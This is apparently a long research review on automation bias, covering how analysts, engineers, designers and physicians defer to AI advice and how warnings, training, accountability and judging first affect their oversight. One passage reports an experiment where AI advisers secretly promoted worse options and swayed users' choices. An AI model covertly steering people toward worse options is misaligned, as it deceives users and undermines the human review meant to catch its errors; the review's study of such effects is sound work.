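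IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news article, reports that the researchers warn many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. They also worry that AI safety reviews could become less independent. At the booking company, a second engineer who reviewed the plan with the same agent would add less assurance than one who reviewed it independently.

### How the analysts explained their choices

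After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to explain, without looking back at their conversations with the agent, why they had chosen each option over the alternative. 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Some commentators think the analysts were deceived about their own reasoning. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas, who it says works at Google DeepMind, as calling the result classic subconscious manipulation. The KIberblick article is titled, in translation, "Experts follow the agent without noticing".

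The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and nearly half didn't rate the recommendation as more their own. The questionnaire also asked for reasons, and someone who has accepted an argument will usually give the argument, not its source. An engineer asked why the booking service needs a relational database would probably talk about linked tables, even if the agent had brought them up first. So analysts who didn't mention the agent were not necessarily denying its influence.

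An experiment with estate agents shows more clearly that experts can deny being influenced. According to The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted being swayed, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

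From the analysts' answers, Turner draws the more modest conclusion that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. That seems right even if the analysts were sincere. A manager would learn more from a record of who first proposed each option.

The analysts' confidence ratings would not have helped a manager tell which of them had thought about the alternatives either. The analysts rated their confidence from 0, no better than a coin flip, to 100, where they would stake their professional reputation on the recommendation. Those who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. Similar ratings make sense if both options are defensible.

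### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

The trial also provides some evidence in the agent's favour. Eleven analysts from the same recruitment pool did the task without it, and 新智元 reports that six of them (55%) made a mistake in their method or code that invalidated their results. Of the 50 analysts who used the agent, three (6%) did. The assessors didn't know which analyses came from which group. Analysts with the agent were also faster, taking a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

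The gap in serious flaws is too large to put down to chance, but the 11 analysts who worked without the agent chose to do so. They may have been less skilled or less careful than the others, which would account for some of the difference. Or they may have been more confident in their abilities, perhaps with good reason, in which case the agent's benefit could be even larger. The 55% is also very imprecise because it is based on only 11 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 79%.

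Even with random assignment, this comparison would be weak evidence of how well analysts review an agent's work, because it counts only the flaws left in the finished analyses. The same count could result if the agent made many mistakes and the analysts caught nearly all of them, or if it made three and the analysts caught none.

A smaller study suggests that the risk depends on how people use an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test from a large American company's hiring process. People who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegation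 caused the invalid solutions. People who find a task difficult may delegate more of it and also make more mistakes.

IT之家 reports that the analysts' research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent's lean influenced them. Perhaps expertise helps people recognise an invalid method but gives them no reason to reject a valid one. Expertise doesn't always help when there is a correct answer, either. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

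The trial was also poorly suited to finding a benefit of expertise, because it had no real novices for comparison and 50 people are too few to reveal a moderate difference. Knowledge of the subject might matter more than knowledge of statistics. For example, an agronomist who had watched farmers raise their yields by overspending on fertiliser might have insisted on yield per unit of cost.

### Is it a failure to follow a defensible lean?

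The analysts may well have done nothing wrong. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes a right answer, so accepting wrong advice counts as a mistake. When two options are defensible, someone still has to choose, and agreeing with a sound argument is a reasonable way to do it. Deliberating longer takes time that could go to something more important.

Options that an expert finds equally defensible may not be equally good for the client. For example, yield per hectare suits a board that wants more food from the same land, while yield per unit of cost suits one that wants its members to spend less. An analyst who lets the agent choose may never ask which the board wants. Turner makes the related point that an analysis can have correct code and look sound but depend heavily on choices its author barely considered. He suggests instructing the agent to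 make such choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

It's also debatable whether every pair of options was evenly matched. A board deciding whether to extend a service to every farm seems to need an estimate for every farm, not just for those that volunteered. If so, some analysts who followed the agent's lean towards the enrolled farms did make a mistake. But the enrolled farms are the ones that would lose the service if the board ended it, so an estimate for them is still relevant.

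We can't assume the 72-point effect extends to bad advice, because a bad option gives an expert a reason to object. Still, bad advice can sway people. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which AI advisers that secretly promoted worse options raised the odds of people preferring those options roughly five- to eightfold. In financial decisions, 86.8% of participants called one version of this adviser helpful, and 78.9% said the same of a version that also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. But the participants were making everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and had no professional training to help them.

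In the analysts' trial, the agent sometimes favoured a recommendation that contradicted the analyst's own estimate, such as extending a service that seemed to fall short of the threshold. This was the closest thing to bad advice in the trial. The agent's preference raised the share of analysts who recommended a policy at odds with their estimate by 23 percentage points. This could be chance (p = 0.110), but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

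The trial gives stronger evidence that analysts often had no view of their own to conflict with the agent's. This matters most for flaws that are matters of judgement. An engineer can find the five-minute cache by reading the brief, but probably needs their own rough estimate to notice that a six-week schedule is too short. If six weeks were reasonable, deferring to the agent would not be an error, but the engineer would be no better prepared to notice an unreasonable schedule in another plan.

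### Persuasion or going along?

What would help depends on whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. If its arguments persuaded them, hearing the best argument for the other option should change many of their choices. If they went along to save effort, they might not read a second argument. The analysts' repetition of the agent's arguments fits both explanations, because those who simply went along would still have needed to give a reason on the questionnaire.

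KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first number or proposal people encounter pulls their later judgements towards it. The agent usually spoke first, but it also gave arguments, so the trial can't show whether speaking first would have been enough to produce the result. The analysts may also have kept the agent's option because the agent had already written the code and changing it meant more work.

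To separate these explanations, researchers could vary the agent's recommendation and its argument independently. The table shows what they should expect to find.

| What the analyst receives | If arguments persuade | If analysts go along |
|---|---|---|
| An argument for one option, without a recommendation | Large effect | Small effect |
| A recommendation without an argument | Small effect | Large effect |

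In every group, the agent should supply working code for both options, so that rejecting its recommendation takes no extra effort. Some analysts should get the same recommendation and argument from a colleague. The original trial lacked this comparison, and a colleague with a good argument might also have changed 60% of the opposing views.

A recommendation without an argument could still persuade someone who believes that the agent knows more than they do. To help distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who only went along, researchers could have them do a similar analysis for another client some weeks later, without the agent. Those who were persuaded should mostly keep the option the agent favoured, and the others should return to their usual choice. The researchers would need to know each analyst's usual choice, perhaps from earlier work.

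The same researchers could test resistance to bad advice by making the agent's favoured option progressively worse. The options would range from a defensible measure, as in the original trial, to a comparison of enrolled farms with the rest that didn't adjust for any differences between them. That comparison would credit the service with any advantages the enrolled farms already had. A control group would receive the same data and code without a recommendation, to show how many analysts choose the invalid method unprompted. If the share choosing the agent's option fell from 86% for the defensible measure to near the control group's level for the invalid one, analysts would be deferring mainly where it does little harm. If it stayed well above that level, their approval would be a weak safeguard against bad advice.

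## What has been observed in engineering and visual design?

Designers sometimes follow AI proposals too readily and sometimes reject good ones. Studies that compared designers with and without AI measured how good or varied the designs were, not how many flaws the designers caught. The other studies had no group working without AI.

### Teams designing truss bridges

*A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment, tested how a deep-learning AI affected teams whose members worked in different places. The teams designed truss bridges, which are built from frameworks of straight bars. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the problem, so the teams had to adapt.

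The AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams throughout. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, teams with the AI started ahead of the others but later lost their lead or fell behind. The university attributes the harm to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence, but Zhang and colleagues discuss only possible reasons.

Strong teams could have done worse because they accepted bad suggestions from the AI or because they lost time considering them, so the harm doesn't show that they missed errors. An AI that gives every team similar suggestions might also bring the performance of weak and strong teams closer together. *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern in other creative work, where generative AI worsened the performance of people whose creative potential was above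 the median.

However, AI doesn't always harm skilled designers. *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Song and colleagues in which people designed better drones with AI than alone, whether or not they considered themselves experts.

### Confidence and bad advice

Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 20 problems in which 100 mechanical engineering students tried to increase a truss's strength relative to its weight. On each problem, the students chose a change, saw the AI's suggestion, then accepted it or made any other change. They learned immediately whether their final choice had helped. The AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half.

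Students gained five points for a helpful change and lost five for a harmful one. Their first choices averaged about −35 points over the 20 problems, which means they were right about a third of the time. The good AI was therefore much more accurate than the students, and the poor one somewhat less accurate.

Among students with the poor AI, those with less confidence in their own ability accepted more of its suggestions. This was true even of confidence measured before the first problem, so the pattern can't be fully explained by students losing confidence after following bad advice. Actual skill had almost no relationship to how often they accepted suggestions (a correlation of −0.04). Confidence seems to have mattered more than skill, although these correlations can't show that low confidence caused the reliance.

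Carnegie Mellon University reports that people often blame themselves for an AI's poor performance, which can lead them to rely on bad advice. The clearest evidence comes from chess rather than design. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles with AI advice. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that poor advice lowered participants' self-confidence, which then influenced whether they accepted suggestions.

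In the truss task, the AI's accuracy made no difference to participants' self-confidence at first. Their self-confidence fell when the accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved. If participants were only blaming themselves for the AI's bad advice, that doesn't easily explain why their self-confidence also fell when the advice got better.

### Unusual-looking drones

How a proposal looks can affect whether engineers choose it. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists and 127 from an engineering design course, to choose among AI-generated drones. The students solved three problems, with sets of 2, 8 and 16 drones, and judged each set from pictures, from performance figures, and from both. The table shows how often they chose the drone that the researchers' formula ranked best.

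| Drones to choose from | Pictures only | Figures only | Both | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% | 6.3% |

With only pictures, the students did much worse than if they had guessed at random. They preferred symmetrical drones with the body and all the propellers at the same height, but the best drone in every problem broke this pattern. Pictures might help when the best design looks ordinary, but the experiment didn't test that.

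The first problem is the clearest case of a worse choice. In the simulator, the better drone hovered for 429 seconds, lifted 50 kg and cost $657, while the other hovered for 212 seconds, lifted 27 kg and cost $845. Only 3% of answers favoured the worse drone when students saw just the figures, but 36% did when they also saw the pictures. Of the 155 answers that favoured the better drone on the figures alone, 55 switched.

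These students may have had good reasons to switch. The researchers had told them that the designs might not work in real life and that they should use their own engineering judgement. The simulator could have missed problems with crosswinds or maintenance, and nobody built the drones to check. One participant doubted that the drone with the best figures in another set would work at all.

The researchers' choice of the best drone is also more debatable in the larger sets. Their formula gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. But effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so the formula nearly counts lift twice. In the set of 16, the top-ranked drone cost $1,584 and hovered for 238 seconds. Another cost $646 and hovered for 210 seconds, but lifted much less. Someone with a light load could reasonably prefer the cheaper one, and students chose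 it in 24% of answers when they saw only the figures.

The AI generated these drones but didn't recommend any of them, so the results are not evidence of automation bias. They do suggest that an agent could influence a reviewer through the pictures and charts in its plan, even if the numbers are correct.

### Deliberately wrong advice about brackets

Nandy and colleagues came closer to testing whether engineers catch bad advice. In two experiments with 90 participants in total, they asked people to choose the better of two jet-engine brackets. Participants had to balance strength against weight in the first experiment, and the second added manufacturing time. They could inspect 3D models and graphs of each bracket's performance, and they received suggestions from a simulated AI. Some suggestions favoured the better bracket, some the worse one, and some picked arbitrarily between two that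 were about equal. The researchers had warned participants that the suggestions might be wrong.

When one bracket was better, people followed the suggestions less than expected, and often did worse as a result. When the brackets were about equal, they followed the arbitrary suggestions too often, but only in the experiment with two objectives. Showing a similar bracket as an explanation made no detectable difference.

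However, some of those choices may not have been mistakes. The researchers ranked 381 brackets in layers. The first layer contained every bracket that no other bracket beat on all objectives. They found each later layer the same way, after removing the brackets already ranked. This invented example shows how the ranking can mislead.

| Bracket | Mass | Bending under load | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
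| A | 1.0 kg | 1.0 mm | First |
| B | 0.6 kg | 2.1 mm | Second |
| C | 0.5 kg | 2.0 mm | First |

Bracket B is in the second layer because C is both lighter and stiffer than B. But someone choosing between A and B doesn't see C, and could reasonably take B to save weight, even though the ranking would count A as better. Nandy and colleagues note that participants saw only two brackets at a time, while the simulated AI ranked each one against the full set. Unless the researchers also compared each pair directly, the results could overstate how often people failed to follow good advice.

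### A score for advertisements

Professional designers who work with an AI every day describe a mixture of trust, doubt and compliance. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company. An AI scores each of their designs on its predicted performance, and the designers must normally revise a design until it outscores the project's most successful current advertisement. They typically finish about nine designs a day, and in principle no other designer reviews the work before it goes to the sales department.

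One of the 12 said they now "rarely disagree" with the scores, but others remained doubtful. One of the most experienced designers distrusted the AI after it gave a high score to a picture of the Earth exploding, in a campaign aimed at women. Another had tried to get the highest possible scores but lost interest after seeing how the advertisements performed. Trust is hard to judge from behaviour because company rules require designers to beat the score even when they think it is wrong.

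One designer said they no longer needed to ask colleagues what they thought of an image, because the AI supplied the answer. A tool can therefore remove an independent check that might catch errors, even in a company where many designers remain sceptical of it.

These are remarks from interviews rather than measured errors. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the AI, and a manager selected the interviewees, who may have held back criticism. Even so, ten of the 12 complained about the time they spent adjusting designs to get a winning score. The company can measure how published advertisements perform, but nearly all of those have passed the AI's test. To find out when designers are right to disagree, the company would also have to publish some low-scoring designs that they preferred.

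### Taking the top pick

Experience doesn't always stop designers from relying on an AI's recommendations. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design*, Ataei, Matejka and colleagues (2025) watched ten people, two of them experienced gear designers, design a set of gears for a wind turbine. Participants spent ten minutes with an AI that generated complete designs and ten minutes with one that recommended one part at a time and ranked the options.

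The researchers saw one of the experienced designers simply choose the AI's top pick. When the AI rated every position for a part equally, he became frustrated that it didn't tell him which was best, and he didn't try to use his own intuition. But he rejected some top picks because he thought they would make the design needlessly complex. He later said that next time he would sketch a design himself first.

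The other experienced designer noticed that the AI had left out the gears' load ratings, so there was no way to tell whether the gears could transmit the necessary torque, or turning force.

Three of the ten participants produced a design that met every requirement when the AI generated complete designs, and one did so when participants chose part by part. These counts don't measure how often participants missed errors, because the screen showed them how far each design was from the targets, and most had time for only one or two attempts when working part by part. The study therefore describes one expert deferring to the AI, but it doesn't measure how often experts accept bad recommendations.

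### Wrong loads and blocked bolt holes

*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest measured failures. The researchers asked 20 people with mechanical engineering backgrounds to design a bracket for a ship's engine. The participants knew the design program but had never used its generative feature, which creates shapes to fit the forces, materials and clearances a designer specifies.

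Five participants worked without support. The other 15 had a voice assistant that they believed was an AI but that a person secretly controlled. Depending on the group, the assistant asked questions, encouraged planning and sketching, or gave whatever help an outside expert thought useful. The software generated about 20 brackets for each participant, who then chose three. The researchers scored the best of the three. The table's counts for the supported group combine all three kinds of help.

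| The chosen bracket | No support (5 people) | Support (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had correctly specified loads | 0 | 8 |
| Passed structural analysis | 0 | 11 |
| Was neither too light nor too heavy | 0 | 9 |
| Left room for the bolts | 2 | 13 |
| Fitted the available space | 3 | 12 |

All five unsupported designers specified the loads incorrectly, and all of their chosen brackets failed the structural analysis. The designers, not the AI, made the original mistake, but the software turned it into finished-looking brackets, and the designers didn't catch the problem when choosing among them. If support had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.8% chance that all five of their brackets would be among the nine that failed.

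Three of the supported designers specified the loads incorrectly but still produced a bracket that passed. A good result can therefore hide a wrong assumption, which might make the next design fail. Similarly, if the engineer tells the booking agent that the company has 200 staff when it has 2,000, the agent could write a plan that is sensible for 200 people but unsuitable for the actual company.

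The assistant's questions helped some people find their mistakes. One designer could see that the brackets looked weak but didn't know why. When the assistant asked why the software might have produced those shapes, the designer realised that the loads were wrong and corrected them. Another designer had specified the loads correctly but began to doubt them after the assistant asked about incorrect loads, and changed them for the worse.

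The experiment shows that people can miss serious errors when they use generative design for the first time, but no group designed the bracket without it. Engineers who build a part by hand and analyse it as they go might notice a wrong load sooner, or they might repeat the same mistake in every analysis.

### Fixation on AI-generated images

AI-generated images can also cause design fixation. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people sketched ideas after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than the baseline group, who worked without it. The AI users also produced fewer ideas, and their ideas were less varied and less original.

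The example could influence people's sketches directly or through the AI. Some people included features of the example in their prompts, so the AI's images repeated them. Fixation scores for the sketches and the AI images had a moderate positive correlation. Other people moved away from the example but became fixated on the AI's images. Asking an agent for more alternatives may therefore not help much if the request already contains the idea the engineer is stuck on.

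Xu and colleagues suggest fixation as one possible reason why 55 answers switched to the worse drone after students saw the pictures. If so, the students would have been fixated on what drones usually look like, not on anything the AI proposed. An unfamiliar AI design might even have broken the fixation if the students had trusted the numbers.

The experiment by Fu and colleagues seems to show the opposite, because AI made people's work look more original. Thirty-six people designed advertisements for a research group, once with generative AI and once without. Five members of the group and 155 online volunteers rated the 105 resulting designs without knowing which were made with AI. Both sets of raters found the AI-assisted designs more creative and unconventional, but not more useful.

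Both results can be true because Fu and colleagues rated finished advertisements and didn't measure how closely people stuck to an earlier example. As in the design studies that Sio and colleagues combined, people may consider fewer kinds of idea but produce more novel ones. Judging by the ratings, a proposal can impress reviewers with its originality without serving the client any better.

### No experiment with planted flaws

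The main gap in the evidence is the lack of an experiment that plants flaws in designs proposed by an AI and counts how many the reviewers catch. A 2026 search found none. The bracket experiments by Nandy and colleagues are the closest in engineering, but participants chose between two visible options, so the experiments didn't test for omission errors.

Two studies resemble the review of AI design decisions in other ways. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), people looked for defects in AI-generated images after training on 11 examples. But they knew their job was to find defects, whereas an engineer reviewing a plan also wants to start the project. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used five AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Three contained one planted error each, such as a missing step, and the other two were sound.

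Researchers could adapt this method to design by deliberately leaving a step out of some plans for a service like the booking system. They would need a comparison group that gets no advice, and they should vary which plan contains each flaw. In the writing study, each error appeared in only one task, so a difference in how often people caught two errors could have come from the tasks rather than the errors.

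## Can reviewers be warned, trained or made to judge first?

Warnings and training sometimes make people follow wrong advice less often. But in the one experiment here that tested training on both kinds of error, training reduced commission errors and left omission errors unchanged. Making people accountable has had mixed results. In a trial published in November 2026, physicians who made their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer did no better than those who saw the answer first.

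### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 pictures. Its recommendations were wrong for ten pictures, which all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

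In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of the 198 people recruited online read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this warning with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but got no help from the AI.

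In the table, each recommendation counts as a proposal to accept or reject. The rates for correct advice come from pictures with the opposite mix of colours, which were equally close calls. For the group without the AI, the rates show how often people's answers differed from what the AI would have recommended. d′ (how well people tell wrong advice from correct advice) and c (how much evidence they need before rejecting it) are calculated from the published error rates.

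| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no information | 71% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| First, told "80% correct" | 80% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| First, told "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Second, no warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Second, general warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Third, no warning | 65% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Third, general warning | 68% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
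| Third, without the AI | 96% | 13% | 2.9 | −0.3 |

In the first two experiments, warned participants rejected more of the wrong advice and hardly any more of the correct advice, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart. In the third, the same general warning made almost no difference. In the second and third experiments combined, people followed 24% of the wrong recommendations with the warning and 32% without it. People working alone misclassified 4% of the same pictures. The warning therefore removed about 30% of the errors that the AI had added.

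The last row also gives some evidence of how advice affects reviewers. People with the AI were somewhat worse than people working alone at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and needed much more evidence before disagreeing with it. These figures are rough because they pool everyone's answers, and individuals varied widely.

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy, but their evidence is weak. Students who read "20% wrong" followed wrong advice less often than those who read "80% correct", but this difference could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and students given no such information. It appeared only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more.

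The warning may have done more good after people stopped using the AI. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI kept making its characteristic mistake when they worked alone. They misclassified 15% of the relevant pictures if they had read the warning and 24% if they hadn't, compared with 6% for people who had never used the AI. The difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant, but there was a similar one in the second experiment (14% and 28%). An engineer who has approved several five-minute caches might likewise put one in their own plan.

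The warning may have done so little while the AI was on partly because most people had already worked out for themselves that the AI made mistakes. More than 80% of the participants who used the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning. On average, both groups put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations.

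### More checking, same choices

People who check more because of a warning don't necessarily decide better. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, most of them psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and each set of ratings contained three deliberate mistakes. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the software didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the pages on individual applicants.

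One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems sometimes make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for the other group. For the second job, the only clear increase was in the time spent on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which was 32 seconds, compared with 15. The transcripts could not have exposed the planted mistakes. Many of the programmers who missed hidden bugs in an agent's code also checked material that could not have exposed them.

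On average, the warned group chose 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the group with basic instructions chose 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the warned group rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. This is worrying because a manager who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the warning worked.

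The task in Kupfer and colleagues' study was too easy to rule out a benefit. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. Their measure, the number of suitable applicants chosen, is also less direct than the number of dashboard mistakes people noticed.

### Training about automation bias

Training can go beyond a warning and describe the mistakes people tend to make with automation. In a second experiment in her report to NASA, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulated cockpit, some alone and some in pairs. The panel again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. One group learned that they could check the panel against the gauges and the map. A second group learned that they must check every instruction. The third group was told the same, and also learned that people over-rely on automated aids, what omission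 and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions obeyed (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Ordering students to check had no reliable effect by itself. Skitka also added the word "Verify" to each of the panel's instructions for half of the participants, and this had no reliable effect either. Students who had learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

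The training had no detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew the same distinction when they published the experiment in 2000. The distinction makes sense if the difficulty lies in knowing when to check. When a wrong instruction appears on the panel, a student who remembers the training can glance at the gauge it refers to. When the panel stays blank, nothing prompts the student to look. To avoid omission errors, students would have had to watch the gauges constantly while steering, and training about automation bias doesn't increase how much they can attend to at once.

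An engineer with this training might compare each proposal in the booking plan with the brief and find that the five-minute cache is too slow. But checking the proposals one by one would not reveal that the plan leaves out time for moving old bookings, because none of the proposals covers it.

Longer training doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received some flawed advice still scored much lower than the others. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse through the day, and antibodies typical of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI diagnosed ALS instead, citing the results of an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. A course on evaluating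 AI output ought to help people notice a reference to missing evidence. But as Bihorac points out, everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it can. All the students in the space capsule experiment had heard that the aid was imperfect, but those who had also seen it fail were much less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis.

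### Is awareness enough for the AI Act?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of certain products. The European Commission has estimated that they make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. The requirement probably doesn't cover an agent that plans a room-booking service.

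Vicente and Matute tested warnings about the AI's errors, whereas Article 14 is about people's own tendency to rely on the AI. The cockpit training is closer to what the law requires because it taught students about that tendency directly. If its results carry over, overseers who satisfy Article 14 will follow fewer wrong recommendations but will still miss problems that the system doesn't flag. Awareness is therefore useful, but it isn't an adequate safeguard on its own.

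Laux and Ruschemeier object to the way the law divides responsibility. The provider must make people aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. A provider can put a notice on the screen, but it can't control how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour. Under a separate article, the organisation must choose overseers with the necessary skills, but it doesn't share the provider's duty to enable awareness of the bias.

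The awareness rule will also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier think this will often be difficult or impossible to establish. The same difficulty arises with design decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written to accompany the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and users should be accountable. Referring to current research would at least let the standards change if better remedies appear.

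### A second person

Pairs of students in the cockpit experiment did no better than students working alone. This is surprising because two people have two chances to spot each problem. Students missed about 31% of the unannounced events on average. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31).

The pairs came nowhere near that. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility for a task. Another is that the second student was busy. The first student steered and pressed the buttons, while the second was supposed to help watch the instruments and also work through 75 multiplication problems, which Skitka meant to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties.

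The result gives reason to doubt that asking a busy colleague to watch the same review will help. It applies less to a colleague who examines the plan separately and has nothing else to do. The students shared a screen and a panel, so whatever distracted one student from the gauges may well have distracted the other.

### Accountability

Holding reviewers accountable may make them check more carefully, but the results depend on what people are held accountable for, and perhaps on whether they feel accountable. Among professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect, though pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors.

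Kupfer and colleagues cite a more encouraging flight simulation experiment from 2000, also by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Participants relied on automation less uncritically when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A company that mainly holds its engineers responsible for starting projects on time would create a different incentive and might get less checking.

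In Kupfer and colleagues' own hiring experiment, a third group of participants read that data protection law obliged them to check the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. This group felt more responsible than the others, but did not check the ratings more or choose better than the group given basic instructions.

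Of the researchers' two explanations, the more likely seems to be that people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated, so even the group with basic instructions may have felt accountable. If so, laboratory experiments could underestimate the effect of accountability at work, where an engineer may approve dozens of plans without anyone asking about them. The researchers also suggest that people perform better when they must answer for how they reached a decision than when they must answer for its outcome. That doesn't explain their result very well, since these participants expected to explain their reasoning.

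*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a clearer result. In this experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding students accountable eliminated this difference. The accountable students may have checked each suggestion more carefully, or they may have started ignoring an aid that was wrong so often. Ignoring the aid works well if it is poor but would be wasteful with an agent whose plans are mostly sound. The result also needs repeating, because the 52 students were spread over four conditions.

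### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's have to look at the evidence themselves. They can't anchor on the AI's proposal, and once they see it, any disagreement is obvious. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think when they might otherwise just accept the advice.

Judging first could, in principle, also reduce omission errors, which training did not do. An engineer who reads the old code and lists the necessary tasks before opening the agent's plan may write down "move the old bookings", then notice that the plan has no such step. But this works only if the engineer thinks of the task unaided. Suppose the engineer lists it 60% of the time and, after listing it, notices the gap in the plan 90% of the time. The method then catches the flaw in 54% of reviews (0.6 × 0.9). When the engineer doesn't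 think of the task, comparing the lists won't expose the gap, and their agreement may be falsely reassuring.

People can also abandon a good first answer, as some of the general practitioners did in the experiment by Goddard and colleagues. Judging first seems to make people feel better about their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues cite a hiring study in which people who examined the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their choice, and felt more capable, than people who saw the ranking first. But satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy, as the warned group in Kupfer and colleagues' own experiment showed.

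*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a recent randomised trial from the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

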